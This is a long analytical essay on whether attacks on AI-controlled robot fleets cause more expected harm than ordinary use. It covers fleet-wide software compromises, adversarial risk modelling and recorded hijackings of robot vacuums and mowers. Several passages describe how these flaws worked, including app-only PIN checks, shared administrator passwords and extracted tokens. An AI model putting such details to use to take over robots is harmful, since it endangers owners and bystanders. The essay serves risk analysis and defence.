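Attacks now cause 12 units of harm a year and ordinary use causes 8, so the ranking has reversed. Half of the total comes from an event that most of the company's employees will never see.

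The 10% allows for intruders who don't try to hurt anyone. Recorded Future's list of business risks from compromised robots includes stolen designs, financial fraud and stopped production, all of which can be more profitable than injuring workers. Many flaws also don't let an attacker do anything physically dangerous. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. The people who compiled it judged that 81 of 255 robot flaws (about 32%) could have serious physical effects. This only loosely supports a figure like 10%, because it is their own assessment of flaws and not a count of attacks.

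A fairly small change in the estimates would reverse the ranking again. Attacks and ordinary use cause equal expected harm if fleet compromises add 6 units a year instead of 10. This happens if compromises occur once in 33 years instead of once in 20, if their chance of causing harm is 6%, or if their severity is 1,200. Because the robots are only a few years old, it would be very hard to tell whether compromises occur once in 20 years or once in 33.

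The example also counters part of Failure-First's argument, which relies on the number of ordinary instructions, because shared software lets the harm from attacks grow with the fleet too. A fleet of 10,000 robots would receive ten times as many instructions, and ordinary use would cause about 80 units of expected harm a year. If the number of attackers stayed the same and each could reach only one robot, attacks would still cause only 2 units. But a fleet compromise would reach ten times as many robots and, at the same rate and the same harm per robot, would cause 100 units a year. Attacks would then still cause more expected harm than ordinary use, by 102 units to 80.

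### How bad is a severity of 2,000?

One unit in the example is a moderate injury, so 2,000 units is a very large disaster. Doctors and crash investigators often grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) through 2 (moderate) to 6 (virtually unsurvivable). The grades only rank injuries by severity, so an analyst can't multiply by them.

Money values can show how much worse one grade of injury is than another. The US Department of Transportation has long counted a moderate injury as 4.7% of a death and a grade 4 injury as 26.6%, which makes a grade 4 injury between five and six times as bad as a moderate one. The department's recent value for preventing a death is a little over $13 million, so a moderate injury comes to roughly $600,000. The fleet compromise in the example would then cause about $1.2 billion of harm, equivalent to about 94 deaths.

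That seems too high for most warehouses. If only 300 people work near the robots at any moment and each suffers one moderate injury, the severity is 300. The fleet compromise then adds 1.5 units a year, and attacks total 3.5 units compared with 8 for ordinary use. Damaged stock and lost production would add to the harm, but at these values they would have to cost about a billion dollars to make up the difference. A thousand self-driving cars at motorway speed could come much closer to 2,000 units, since every car would have people in or around it. The argument from shared software is therefore much stronger for vehicles than for warehouse robots, and weakest for vacuum cleaners.

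Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate on contact. These limits help engineers decide whether a contact is acceptable, but they don't give a severity value for the formula. A contact at twice the limit isn't necessarily twice as harmful, and the same push may be trivial on level ground and fatal at the top of a staircase.

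Such limits can still cap the harm from an attack, depending on whether the manufacturer builds them into the software or the hardware. An attacker who takes over the robot's computer may be able to change a speed limit set only in software, but can't get more power from a small motor than it can produce.

Privacy loss fits none of these scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and system data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. The Shark flaw could have exposed live video, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. An injury scale would rate all of this as zero severity. An analyst could set a price per affected person, but the estimate would depend heavily on whether the robot was in a hospital ward or an empty warehouse, and on who received the data.

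Counting privacy losses as harm might favour the view that attacks cause more harm, because one intruder can spy through many robots without being near any of them. But it could also raise the estimate of harm from ordinary use, since the G1 sent its data during normal operation, with no outside attacker. Perlo and colleagues warn that robots can monitor people's behaviour and contribute the data to the training of future models without their informed consent. Whether such data collection counts as an attack depends on what the manufacturer intended, which is hard to establish from network traffic.

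### Worst cases, averages and rare disasters

Descriptions of attacks often concentrate on the worst possible outcomes, while accident statistics cover typical ones, so comparing the two will make attacks look worse than they are. In the example, multiplying the two attacks a year by the 5% chance of harm and the severity of a fleet compromise would give 200 units a year, but the table's two attack rows add up to 12. The severity used in each row has to be the average for that kind of event.

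An analyst can also make the opposite error by comparing the worst accident with a typical hack, which may only make a robot play rude messages. In ordinary use, a robot that mixes up two chemicals in a crowded building could hurt more people than most attacks would.

Vivid attack scenarios often involve less physical harm than readers might expect. Recorded Future describes an imaginary munitions factory that buys 100 humanoid robots. Foreign agents steal its designs through the robots' cameras and later send robots into a forbidden area. The factory shuts down for weeks and loses its government contract, but nobody is injured. Recorded Future also considers it almost certain that a major incident involving embodied AI will happen within ten years. Its examples are an injury from a hijacked robot, a long factory shutdown and industrial espionage, so the forecast could come true without anyone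 being hurt.

Averages also become unreliable when a few events cause most of the damage, as they do in cyberattacks on industry. Waterfall Security's *The 2025 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2025), from a company that sells protection for industrial control systems, counted 1,015 sites where cyberattacks impaired physical operations in 2024, up from 412 in 2023. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, points out that three incidents in 2024 hit 600, 200 and 156 sites. Together they account for 94% of the 2024 total. Without them, the total would have been 59, a steep fall from 2023.

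A standard model of this pattern is the power law. If the smallest harmful attack has a severity of 1, then

**Probability that severity exceeds x = x^(−α)**

where α is a number that determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they get worse. For any α above 1, the average severity is α / (α − 1). With α = 1.5, the average is 3 units, and with α = 1.1 it is 11. The typical attack hardly changes. Half of all attacks are below about 1.6 units in the first case and about 1.9 in the second. An analyst with a record of 20 harmful attacks could estimate α with a standard error of about 0.3, which isn't precise enough to distinguish the two cases reliably. The ranking of attacks and accidents could easily depend on which one is right.

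A real fleet has a limited number of robots and can reach a limited number of people, so the severity of an attack has an upper limit, unlike in this model. But when α is near 1, the average severity depends heavily on that limit, so the analyst has to rely on a guess about the worst possible attack.

Waiting for more data would take too long. In the invented fleet, a fleet compromise that causes harm happens once every 200 years on average, so there is a 95% chance that a ten-year record contains none. The estimated harm from attacks would then be about 2 units a year, compared with about 202 if the record contained one. The true figure is 12, so an estimate from a ten-year record is very likely to be far from correct.

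The company would need about 1,000 years of operation without a harmful fleet compromise to conclude with 95% confidence that such compromises are too rare for attacks to cause more expected harm than ordinary use. Ten years of records from each of 100 companies would be much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent years if all the companies bought their robots from the same manufacturer, because one flaw in the shared software could affect all of them in the same week.

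### What attacks on physical systems have done

The clearest industrial case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers uncovered in June 2010. It targeted the control systems of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and outside experts commonly estimate that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. This is close to a fleet compromise, since one piece of software damaged many similar machines. It also took a lot of effort. Work on it probably began by 2005, and most analysts attribute it to governments. There are no confirmed reports that it injured anyone, so its severity would be large in money but about zero on an injury scale.

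A much less capable attacker caused more injuries. In January 2008, according to press reports, a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, altered a television remote control to switch the points on the tram tracks. Four trams derailed and twelve people were hurt. If those were moderate injuries, the total severity was about 12 units, in the same range as the 20 for a harmful attack on one robot in the example. The boy reportedly treated the trams like a train set, so an attacker can injure people without wanting to.

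Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) describes an attack on small power plants spread across many locations in Poland. The attackers left control equipment permanently unusable but caused no blackout. Waterfall Security attributes the attack to the Russian state and calls it a near miss. An analyst would record no harm from it if they counted only injuries and blackouts and left out the cost of replacing the equipment.

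Peterson puts the number of cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025 at 57, fewer than the year before. States were responsible for 3 of them and politically motivated hackers for 11, up from 1 in 2024, although he warns that percentages mean little with numbers this small. Physical consequences in these reports include stopped production, so an incident counted here may not have injured anyone. These cases show that attackers can damage physical systems on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence that such attacks usually injure people.

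Recorded attacks on robots have been milder still. In one of the best-known cases, a hacker used Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout obscenities and racial slurs at people in their homes. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. There is very little evidence that hijacked robots are already a major cause of injury.

This doesn't refute the argument about rare disasters, since under that argument a decade without one is expected. But it is a reason to doubt that each compromise has a high chance of causing harm. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to control robots, and if attackers were eager to use such methods to hurt people, more cases would probably have come to light by now. However, many of the robots hijacked so far, such as vacuum cleaners, are too small or slow to do much damage, so they are a poor guide to the harm someone could do with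 a truck.

### Robots can also fail together by accident

The most important objection is that fleet-wide failures don't require an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. A robot manufacturer could make a similar mistake. If the invented fleet had an accidental failure as frequent and as harmful as the fleet compromise, expected harm from ordinary use would rise by 10 units a year to 18, again exceeding the 12 from attacks.

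Robots that share a model may also all make the same mistake when they meet the same unusual situation. They would usually meet it at different times, causing many separate accidents that a good estimate of the ordinary accident rate already includes. Robots that work close together are an exception. Perlo and colleagues mention that a swarm could get stuck in a physical jam and run people over while trying to free itself.

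Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's distance sensor. The resulting collision may be identical. Across a whole fleet, though, an attack is likely to do more harm than an accident such as a faulty software update. An attacker could wait until people are close to the robots and lock out the operators, whereas many faulty updates would make the robots stop.

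Accidental failures could make up for this by being more common, since manufacturers send out updates often, while attackers first have to break in. Suppose the invented fleet has a dangerous accidental failure once every five years, with the same 10% chance of harm as a fleet compromise and a tenth of the severity. This adds 4 units a year to ordinary use, making the two sides equal at 12. Manufacturers can reduce the harm from accidental failures by sending each update to a few robots first and watching for problems. This precaution is less effective against an attacker who controls the update system and can make malicious software behave normally until every robot has it.

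## The case against assigning a probability to attacks

Failure-First assumed one attack attempt per 100 operating hours, and the invented fleet had two attempts a year plus a fleet compromise every 20 years. Some specialists in terrorism risk object to any such number, however much data an analyst has, because an attacker can look at the company's defences, or even at the analyst's report, and choose a different target, whereas a robot's gripper wears out at the same rate whatever the analyst predicts.

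The critics were writing about the formula that RAND and others used for terrorism, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) lists several faults in the formula that also affect estimates of expected harm. One is that it ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose attackers succeed 90% of the time at one warehouse and 10% at another, and make two attempts a year in total. Multiplying two attempts by the average success rate of 50% gives one successful attack a year. But attackers who know which site is weaker will make both attempts there and succeed 1.8 times a year on average. Calculating each site separately avoids the error, but only if the analyst can predict where the attempts will be made.

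### Attackers who read the estimate, and attackers who wait

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which an estimate becomes wrong because the attacker learns of it. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker rules out the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. Only the third remains, so the two attacks that the experts ranked as most likely now have a probability of zero.

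An estimate can also cause the attack it predicts. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know which attack would work reads the defender's analysis and chooses the one it rates most likely to succeed. A random ranking would have predicted the attack equally well, because the attacker would have followed that too. The same report could therefore turn out to be accurate or inaccurate depending on who read it.

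Few people who attack robots will have read the manufacturer's risk assessment, but they can read public notices about security flaws, such as INCIBE's notice about the Vision 60.

Brown and Cox's patient attacker, who doesn't need to read anything, strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least some threshold, *p*. Suppose the chance varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With a threshold of 50%, half of days are suitable on average, and 75% of attacks succeed. With a threshold of 90%, only one day in ten is suitable, but 95% of attacks succeed. Someone who strikes on every suitable day would succeed about 137 times a year with the lower threshold and about 35 times with the higher one.

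The attack rate and the success rate must therefore come from the same kind of attacker. An analyst who combined the impatient attacker's rate with the patient attacker's success rate would predict 173 successes a year, more than either attacker achieves. Analysts studying attacks on robots risk the same mistake when they take the number of attempts from network logs and the success rate from laboratory tests, because the testers may behave very differently from the people in the logs.

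### The two-target example

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the defender keeps the analysis secret. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, A or B, and cares only about succeeding. Both sides initially believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target.

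A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, because 60% is better than 30%. It assigns attack A a probability of 0 and recommends spending the whole budget on B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker carries it out. Otherwise, with a 40% chance, the attacker tries A, which still has a 30% chance of working. With no defence, the expected deaths are 600,000 from B and 120,000 from A.

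Defending B alone saves 900,000 lives if the attacker uses B, which happens 60% of the time, so it saves 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 800,000 lives whenever either attack succeeds, which averages 480,000 from B and 96,000 from A, or 576,000 in total. The conventional advice to defend B alone would therefore save 36,000 fewer lives on average.

In a third case, the attacker can find out whether each plan would work, and chooses A if both would. The probability of attack A is then 0.3. The probability of attack B is 0.42, because A has to be unworkable (70%) and B workable (60%). The remaining 28% of the time, there is no attack. The table gives Brown and Cox's probabilities and the expected deaths that follow from them.

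| What the attacker can find out | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of attack A can therefore be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, although the defender knows the same things about the targets in every row. The attacker's research changes this probability only if it is quite informative. If the attacker could learn just enough to revise B's chance to 40% or 80% and A's to 25% or 35%, B would always be the better choice and the conventional advice would be right.

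Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest in the third case, where the attacker can check both plans and, unlike in the other cases, may not attack. This is wrong if risk means expected deaths, because the attacker calls off only attacks that would have failed. The chance of a successful attack is 72%, the same as when the attacker can check only B, and higher than the 60% when the attacker can find out nothing.

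The example shows that a defender who ignores the attacker's research can get the probability badly wrong, but not that there is no reasonable probability to use. A defender might think there is a chance *q* that the attacker can check B, and that otherwise the attacker can find out nothing. The probability of attack A is then 0.4 × *q*, and splitting the budget is better if *q* is above 62.5%. Brown and Cox criticize analysts who don't model an attacker's future information, but accept that it can be done in roughly this way, which still requires an estimate of *q*.

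### Hardening one of two robot models

Research of this kind is probably easier against robots than against ports, because many robots are sold to the public. The researcher who found the Shark vacuum flaw tested it on two vacuums he owned. An attacker could buy two competing models and test which is easier to control before attacking a customer's robot.

Suppose the invented fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots is split equally between two models, X and Y. Each model receives one of the two attempted attacks a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of causing harm with a severity of 20. This example leaves out fleet compromises. The company can afford either to harden X thoroughly, which cuts its 5% to 0.5%, or to harden both models a little, which cuts each to 3%.

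| Defence | Expected harm a year if attackers don't react | Expected harm a year if all attackers choose the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 units | 2 units |
| Harden X only | 1.1 units | 2 units |
| Harden both a little | 1.2 units | 1.2 units |

An analyst who treats the attack rates as fixed will recommend hardening only X. If every attacker then switches to Y, the company has wasted its money. Its records will show that attacks on X have stopped, and a manager who looks only at those records may buy more of the same protection.

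The company doesn't need to know exactly how attackers will react, because hardening both models is better if more than one in nine of those who would have attacked X switch to Y. The estimate would be different if some attackers gave up instead of switching. Hardening X could also increase expected harm. If a successful attack on Y had a severity of 40, the fleet's expected harm would start at 3 units a year and rise to 4 if every attack moved to Y.

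RAND recognised this problem in its 2005 monograph, noting that terrorists might respond to better protection in New York by attacking somewhere less protected. It left the relationship between spending and risk reduction for further study.

People also change their behaviour in response to accident prevention. A worker may stand closer to a robot with a good collision sensor. But unlike an attacker, that worker isn't looking for the one robot whose sensor is broken, so the problem is usually much smaller for accidents.

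This switching matters a great deal when the company decides which robots to harden, but it barely affects the comparison with ordinary use. Attacks cause between 1.1 and 2 units of expected harm in the table, and ordinary use in the same fleet causes 8. A change in the total number of attackers could affect the comparison more. In 2021 and 2022, videos on social media showed how to steal the many Kia and Hyundai cars sold in the US without an electronic immobiliser. Insurance claims for thefts of the two makes rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2023. A tenfold rise in attempts on the invented fleet would bring the harm from attacks to 20 units a year, well above the 8 from ordinary use.

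Insurers can set premiums for car theft even though thieves choose their targets and react to locks, because thousands of separate thieves produce a fairly steady total in most years. An analyst could probably estimate the rate of common, unskilled attacks on robots in the same way once enough had occurred. The objection to assigning a probability is much stronger for a fleet compromise, which might depend on the decisions of a single capable group.

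### The dispute over bioterrorism

The academic argument followed a dispute about a study that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. The study ranked 28 disease agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. For each agent, it used an event tree, a branching diagram of the possible events from the decision to attack to the resulting deaths. Experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' choices in each tree.

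At the department's request, a National Research Council committee of scientists reviewed the work. Its *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) found the method largely consistent with accepted practice in nuclear and chemical safety, but pointed out that event trees weren't meant for intelligent adversaries. The committee's final report was much harsher. According to a draft that the department quoted, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input."

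In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members explain the objection by imagining that experts had used the department's method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have assigned a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to its choosing planes. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

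This is a weak argument against the formula itself, because the formula is supposed to add up all the possible plots, and any specific plot looks unlikely in advance when there are so many. The analogy does show that ranking plots one at a time is dangerous, because an analyst can make any plot look negligible by describing it in enough detail.

DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already considered what terrorists want and how they make decisions when they gave their probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had argued at a meeting that experts could do this. The department also argued that the committee's preferred models assume attackers know more than they do. A terrorist planning a biological attack can't be sure which choices will kill the most people, since even the US government's models don't always predict this correctly. An analyst would therefore also have to estimate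 how much harm the attacker expects to cause.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues then made the general case for assigning probabilities to attacks in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). As Brown and Cox quote them, they hold that all probabilities are "conditional on our current state of knowledge", for terrorism as for natural hazards and engineered systems. They call expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. On this view, a probability summarises what the defender knows, and the defender can revise it after learning more.

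They are right that a probability doesn't have to match what the attacker knows. Someone betting on a face-down card can reasonably give it a 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of spades, even if the dealer has seen it. The problem arises when the dealer can hear the bet and then swap the card. Brown and Cox's self-defeating estimate and the robot attacker who switches from X to Y are both examples of this problem. The defender then needs a probability for each defence under consideration, because choosing a defence changes what the attacker does.

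The two sides weren't independent. Brown and Cox sat on the committee, and Bennett had managed the assessment that the committee criticised. Ezell and another of his co-authors, Detlof von Winterfeldt, had also polled experts for the department's reply. The poll found much disagreement among specialists, which is reason enough not to treat either view as settled.

Expert estimates may also be unreliable in practice. Published estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing on questions of this sort. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because the best volunteers in forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run from 2011 predicted political events far better than chance. But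 most of their questions had answers within about a year, which let them practise in a way that isn't possible for an event that happens once in 20 years.

### Making decisions without a single probability

Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least harm after that response. The last column of the robot table is a very simple model of this kind. Parnell and colleagues suggest three more elaborate versions, including one with a third stage in which the defender responds to the attack with the equipment it bought beforehand.

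These models must assume what attackers want, and that assumption is hard to make for attacks on robots. The hacker who made Ecovacs vacuums shout insults wasn't trying to cause the most physical harm, and a model that assumed that goal would have predicted a different attack. The models also usually start with an attacker who has already decided to attack someone. They may predict which robot an attacker would choose, but comparing attacks with accidents also requires knowing how many attackers there are.

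Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which uses a set of possible probabilities instead of one. For each defence, the defender finds the worst result across the set, then chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the two-target example, protecting only B could lead to 342,000 expected deaths, while splitting the budget leads to 144,000 at most. Splitting is therefore the robust choice, even though it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting only B if the attacker can find out nothing.

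The result of robust optimisation depends on which probabilities the analyst includes in the set. If the yearly probability of an attack could be anything from one in three billion to one in two, the result will depend almost entirely on the top of that range, and a company would spend heavily on defending against any attack that someone had once called likely. The method works better when the analyst has a reason to exclude the extremes.

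RAND took a similar approach to dividing security grants among US cities. It wanted the method with the "least egregious errors" across many possible futures, because a single best estimate has a high chance of being wrong. RAND started with a commercial model that estimated deaths from terrorism in 47 urban areas under three outlooks for the terrorist threat. It then looked for one set of city shares, adding up to 100%, that made this total as small as possible:

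**Total error = Σ (city's share under an outlook − estimated share)², counting only estimates that are too low**

RAND ignored overestimates because it considered underprotecting a city worse than overprotecting it. Squaring the errors makes one large underestimate count for more than several small ones.

To test the result, RAND ran thousands of simulations in which each city's true risk could differ from the model's estimate by up to a factor of 100. Its combined estimate had the smallest errors on average, as expected, since RAND had built it from the same model. A much simpler measure, population weighted by density, came fairly close, while population alone did little better than random numbers. RAND then repeated the test using density-weighted population as the starting point for true risk. Density-weighted population did best as long as true risk stayed within a factor of five of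 that starting point. Beyond that, it and the combined estimate had similar average errors.

A robot company could borrow the idea to divide a security budget among its sites, perhaps using the number of people who work close to the robots as its simple measure. The method is less helpful for comparing attacks with accidents, because RAND estimated each city's share of the total risk, and the shares would be the same if the total were a hundred times larger. Ignoring overestimates would also bias the comparison unless the analyst treated accidents the same way.

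### Rating how feasible an attack is

Car manufacturers have largely avoided the argument by rating an attack's feasibility, meaning how easy it would be to carry out, instead of its probability. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) summarises the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in August 2021. Engineers list the ways someone could attack a vehicle and rate each for impact and feasibility. A table called a risk matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level, which helps the manufacturer decide what to fix.

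itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from a company that sells software for this work, explains why the standard doesn't rate probability: "attackers don't roll dice." The entry also describes how to combine steps. If an attack requires several steps, their difficulties add up. If there are several routes to the same result, the easiest one counts. The second rule assumes that attackers will find the weakest point, so it includes some of the reasoning that Cox wanted without requiring anyone to predict how often attacks happen.

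Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues note that the standard requires manufacturers to rate impact and feasibility but does not specify a method for either. One common method considers how much time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attack would take, and how long the attacker would have access to the vehicle. Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel instead use scores from a general system for rating software flaws, based on the route into the vehicle, the complexity of the attack and whether the attacker has to log in. Neither method takes into account how many people have attempted the attack.

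Functional safety standards, which deal with malfunctions, do consider frequency. ISO 26262, the main one for road vehicles, rates a hazard by its severity, by how easily people can avoid the harm, and by exposure, which is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Its guidance puts situations that occupy more than 10% of operating time in the highest exposure class, those between 1% and 10% in the next, and those below 1% lower still. The warehouse worker who is under a forklift's raised load for about 1% of a shift would be near the 1% boundary.

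An exposure rating assumes that the malfunction and the dangerous situation coincide by chance. Attackers can choose when to act, so reusing exposure ratings for attacks without adjustment would be a mistake.

ISO 26262 also sets targets for random hardware failures. For the most critical functions, the target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million operating hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run for 4,000 hours a year would reach that total in 25 years, so an analyst can use a rate of at most 0.04 failures a year in the expected-harm formula. The standard sets no such rate for software errors, which it tries to prevent through careful development. It therefore provides no rate for an AI model's misjudgements either, but a company can calculate one by counting them in operation.

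There is no similar way to turn "medium feasibility" into attacks per year. A robot vacuum and a self-driving truck might be equally easy to take over, while far more people want to take over one than the other. Feasibility can also change quickly. Stealing a Kia became much easier for most people once videos showing how to do it were online, and an engineer who had rated the theft as difficult would have had to redo the rating.

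Rating attacks by feasibility instead of frequency means that attacks and accidents no longer share a unit. A company that follows both standards will have one list of attacks and another of malfunctions, each ranked by priority. It can't add the two lists together or calculate how many medium-risk malfunctions are as bad as one high-risk attack. To do that, it would have to estimate how many people could carry out each attack, how many of them want to, and how often they would try.

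## How often robots are attacked

To turn a feasibility rating into attacks per year, an analyst would normally start by counting past attacks, but there are few attacks on robots to count. Most of the hijackings that make the news are demonstrations by researchers, so a rate based on them would mainly measure how many researchers are looking for ways to hijack robots.

### Hijacked home robots

The best-documented real attacks happened in the US in May 2024. *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), from Australia's ABC News, describes three, all on the Ecovacs Deebot X2. On 24 May, a stranger drove a vacuum around a Minnesota lawyer's living room and screamed racial slurs through its speaker. The same day, someone used another to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Five days later, someone shouted slurs through a third vacuum at its owner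 in El Paso until he unplugged it. The article mentions no injuries, and it is unclear how many vacuums the attackers controlled in total.

Ecovacs told the lawyer that the likely cause was credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites. The camera and remote control also required a four-digit PIN, but only the phone app checked it, so anyone who could get around the app could ignore the PIN. Two researchers had explained this flaw at a hacking conference five months earlier.

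The best-known cases since then aren't attacks. In February 2026, a software engineer called Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that Azdoufal extracted his vacuum's security token, and DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* says he told DJI about the problem and reportedly received a $30,000 reward.

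In May 2026, Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind the 2025 Unitree disclosure, took over a 90-kilogram Yarbo robot mower from about 10,000 kilometres away. He drove it at Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge who had agreed to lie on the ground. *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that Makris stopped the mower in time and Hollister wasn't seriously hurt. Makris said he could get into all of the roughly 11,000 Yarbo mowers in use, and could restart one after its owner had pressed the emergency stop. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* explains that every mower had the same administrator password, and that each update restored it even if the owner had changed it.

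If the Shark vacuum flaw is included, these weaknesses might have let an attacker reach almost 700,000 home robots. The known attacks on home robots in May 2024 involved at least three robots. Using the number of reachable robots as a count of attacks would overstate the known cases by a factor of more than 200,000.

### Robotaxis, delivery robots and factories

Most people who interfere with robots in public don't hack anything. The table lists some of the better-known cases, including two attacks on industrial sites.

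| Event | Machines | What people did | Reported injuries | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums, US, 2024 | At least 3 | Shouted slurs, chased a dog | None | Owners complained and ABC News investigated |
| Robotaxis, San Francisco, 2023 | Unknown | Put traffic cones on bonnets to make the cars stop | None | Activists posted videos |
| Robotaxis, San Francisco, 2025 | About 50 | Ordered Waymo cars to one dead-end street | None | The organiser posted about it |
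| Robotaxis, Los Angeles, 2025 | At least 5 | Set Waymo cars on fire during protests | None linked to the cars | News cameras filmed it |
| Delivery robot, Los Angeles, 2023 | 1 | Tried to steal it | None | The company gave police the robot's video |
| Khouzestan Steel, Iran, 2022 | One plant | Claimed to have caused a fire by hacking machinery | None | The attackers published a video |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Several factories | Broke into company computers, which halted production for about five weeks | None | The company announced it |

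Only some of these incidents are adversarial events. The cones and the mass order qualify because they were meant to make the cars misbehave. The fires and the attempted theft are crimes against robots, but the culprits weren't trying to control them. Including those crimes would raise the count considerably without making it more informative about hijacking.

The industrial cases are also doubtful. Jaguar Land Rover's robots stood idle because the company's computers were down, and there is no public evidence that anyone took control of them. The equipment at Khouzestan Steel was heavy plant machinery rather than AI-controlled robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call Akerbeltz the first documented case of ransomware for industrial robots, but researchers built it to show that such ransomware was possible.

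The record contains several nuisances, some expensive property damage and no confirmed injury from a hijacked robot. In almost every case, someone involved wanted attention or at least didn't mind it. A burglar who used a vacuum's camera to find out when a family was away would have no reason to post a video, so attacks like that may be missing from the record.

### What the count leaves out

Even an accurate count of attacks can't be turned into a rate without the number of robots in service and the hours they ran. The International Federation of Robotics counts more than four million industrial robots in operation worldwide, but this total doesn't show how many are connected to a network. The data on home robots are worse. Three hijackings of Deebot X2s in a year would be a rate of 30 per million robot-years if American homes had contained 100,000 of them, and 300 if they had contained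 10,000.

The data on robotaxis are better. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in mid-2025, so five burned cars amount to roughly 3 per 1,000 car-years. But all five burned during the same protests, so an analyst could equally well record one event that destroyed five cars. One event is much weaker evidence about next year than five separate ones.

Some attacks go unnoticed. The Minnesota lawyer first took the noise from his vacuum for a glitch, reset his password and sat back down. He realised it was an attack only because the intruder kept shouting. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined a server used by Hookii, which makes robot lawnmowers, they found that an outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. That computer could have belonged to an intruder or to a legitimate service, and the amount of data isn't enough to tell which.

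Victims may also notice an attack but fail to get it recorded. When the lawyer complained, an Ecovacs employee repeatedly told him that he should have filmed it. A company may record an attack without mentioning robots. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik of the security firm ESET says that attackers are more likely to get in through stolen credentials, cloud services or the console that manages the fleet than through the robot itself. Investigators might then classify the case as password theft.

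Public trackers, by contrast, count too much. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. Two of its entries describe events that were not attacks: *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) covers a researcher's demonstration on Ecovacs vacuums, and *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) covers Azdoufal's discovery. *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) describes a real attack, but it appears to be the Minnesota case from May 2024, listed under January 2025. Someone who counted these entries by date would find one attack a year from 2024 to 2026, when the correct count is a few attacks in one week of 2024 and none in 2025 or 2026.

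News coverage adds to the confusion because it favours unusual events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, lists 16 reports about the Ecovacs hijackings under one incident. A forklift that crushes someone's foot during an ordinary shift rarely gets that much coverage. VicOne, which sells security for vehicles and robots, says it has tracked more than 20 "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months. That figure combines events that affected people with flaws that researchers found, so it can't be used as a count of attacks.

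The disclosures also come from a fairly small group of people. Makris worked on both the Unitree and Yarbo flaws, and Olivier Laflamme, who published the 2026 attack on Unitree's G1, co-wrote the Hookii study. If a few such people stopped doing this research, the number of published robot hijackings could fall sharply while the danger stayed the same.

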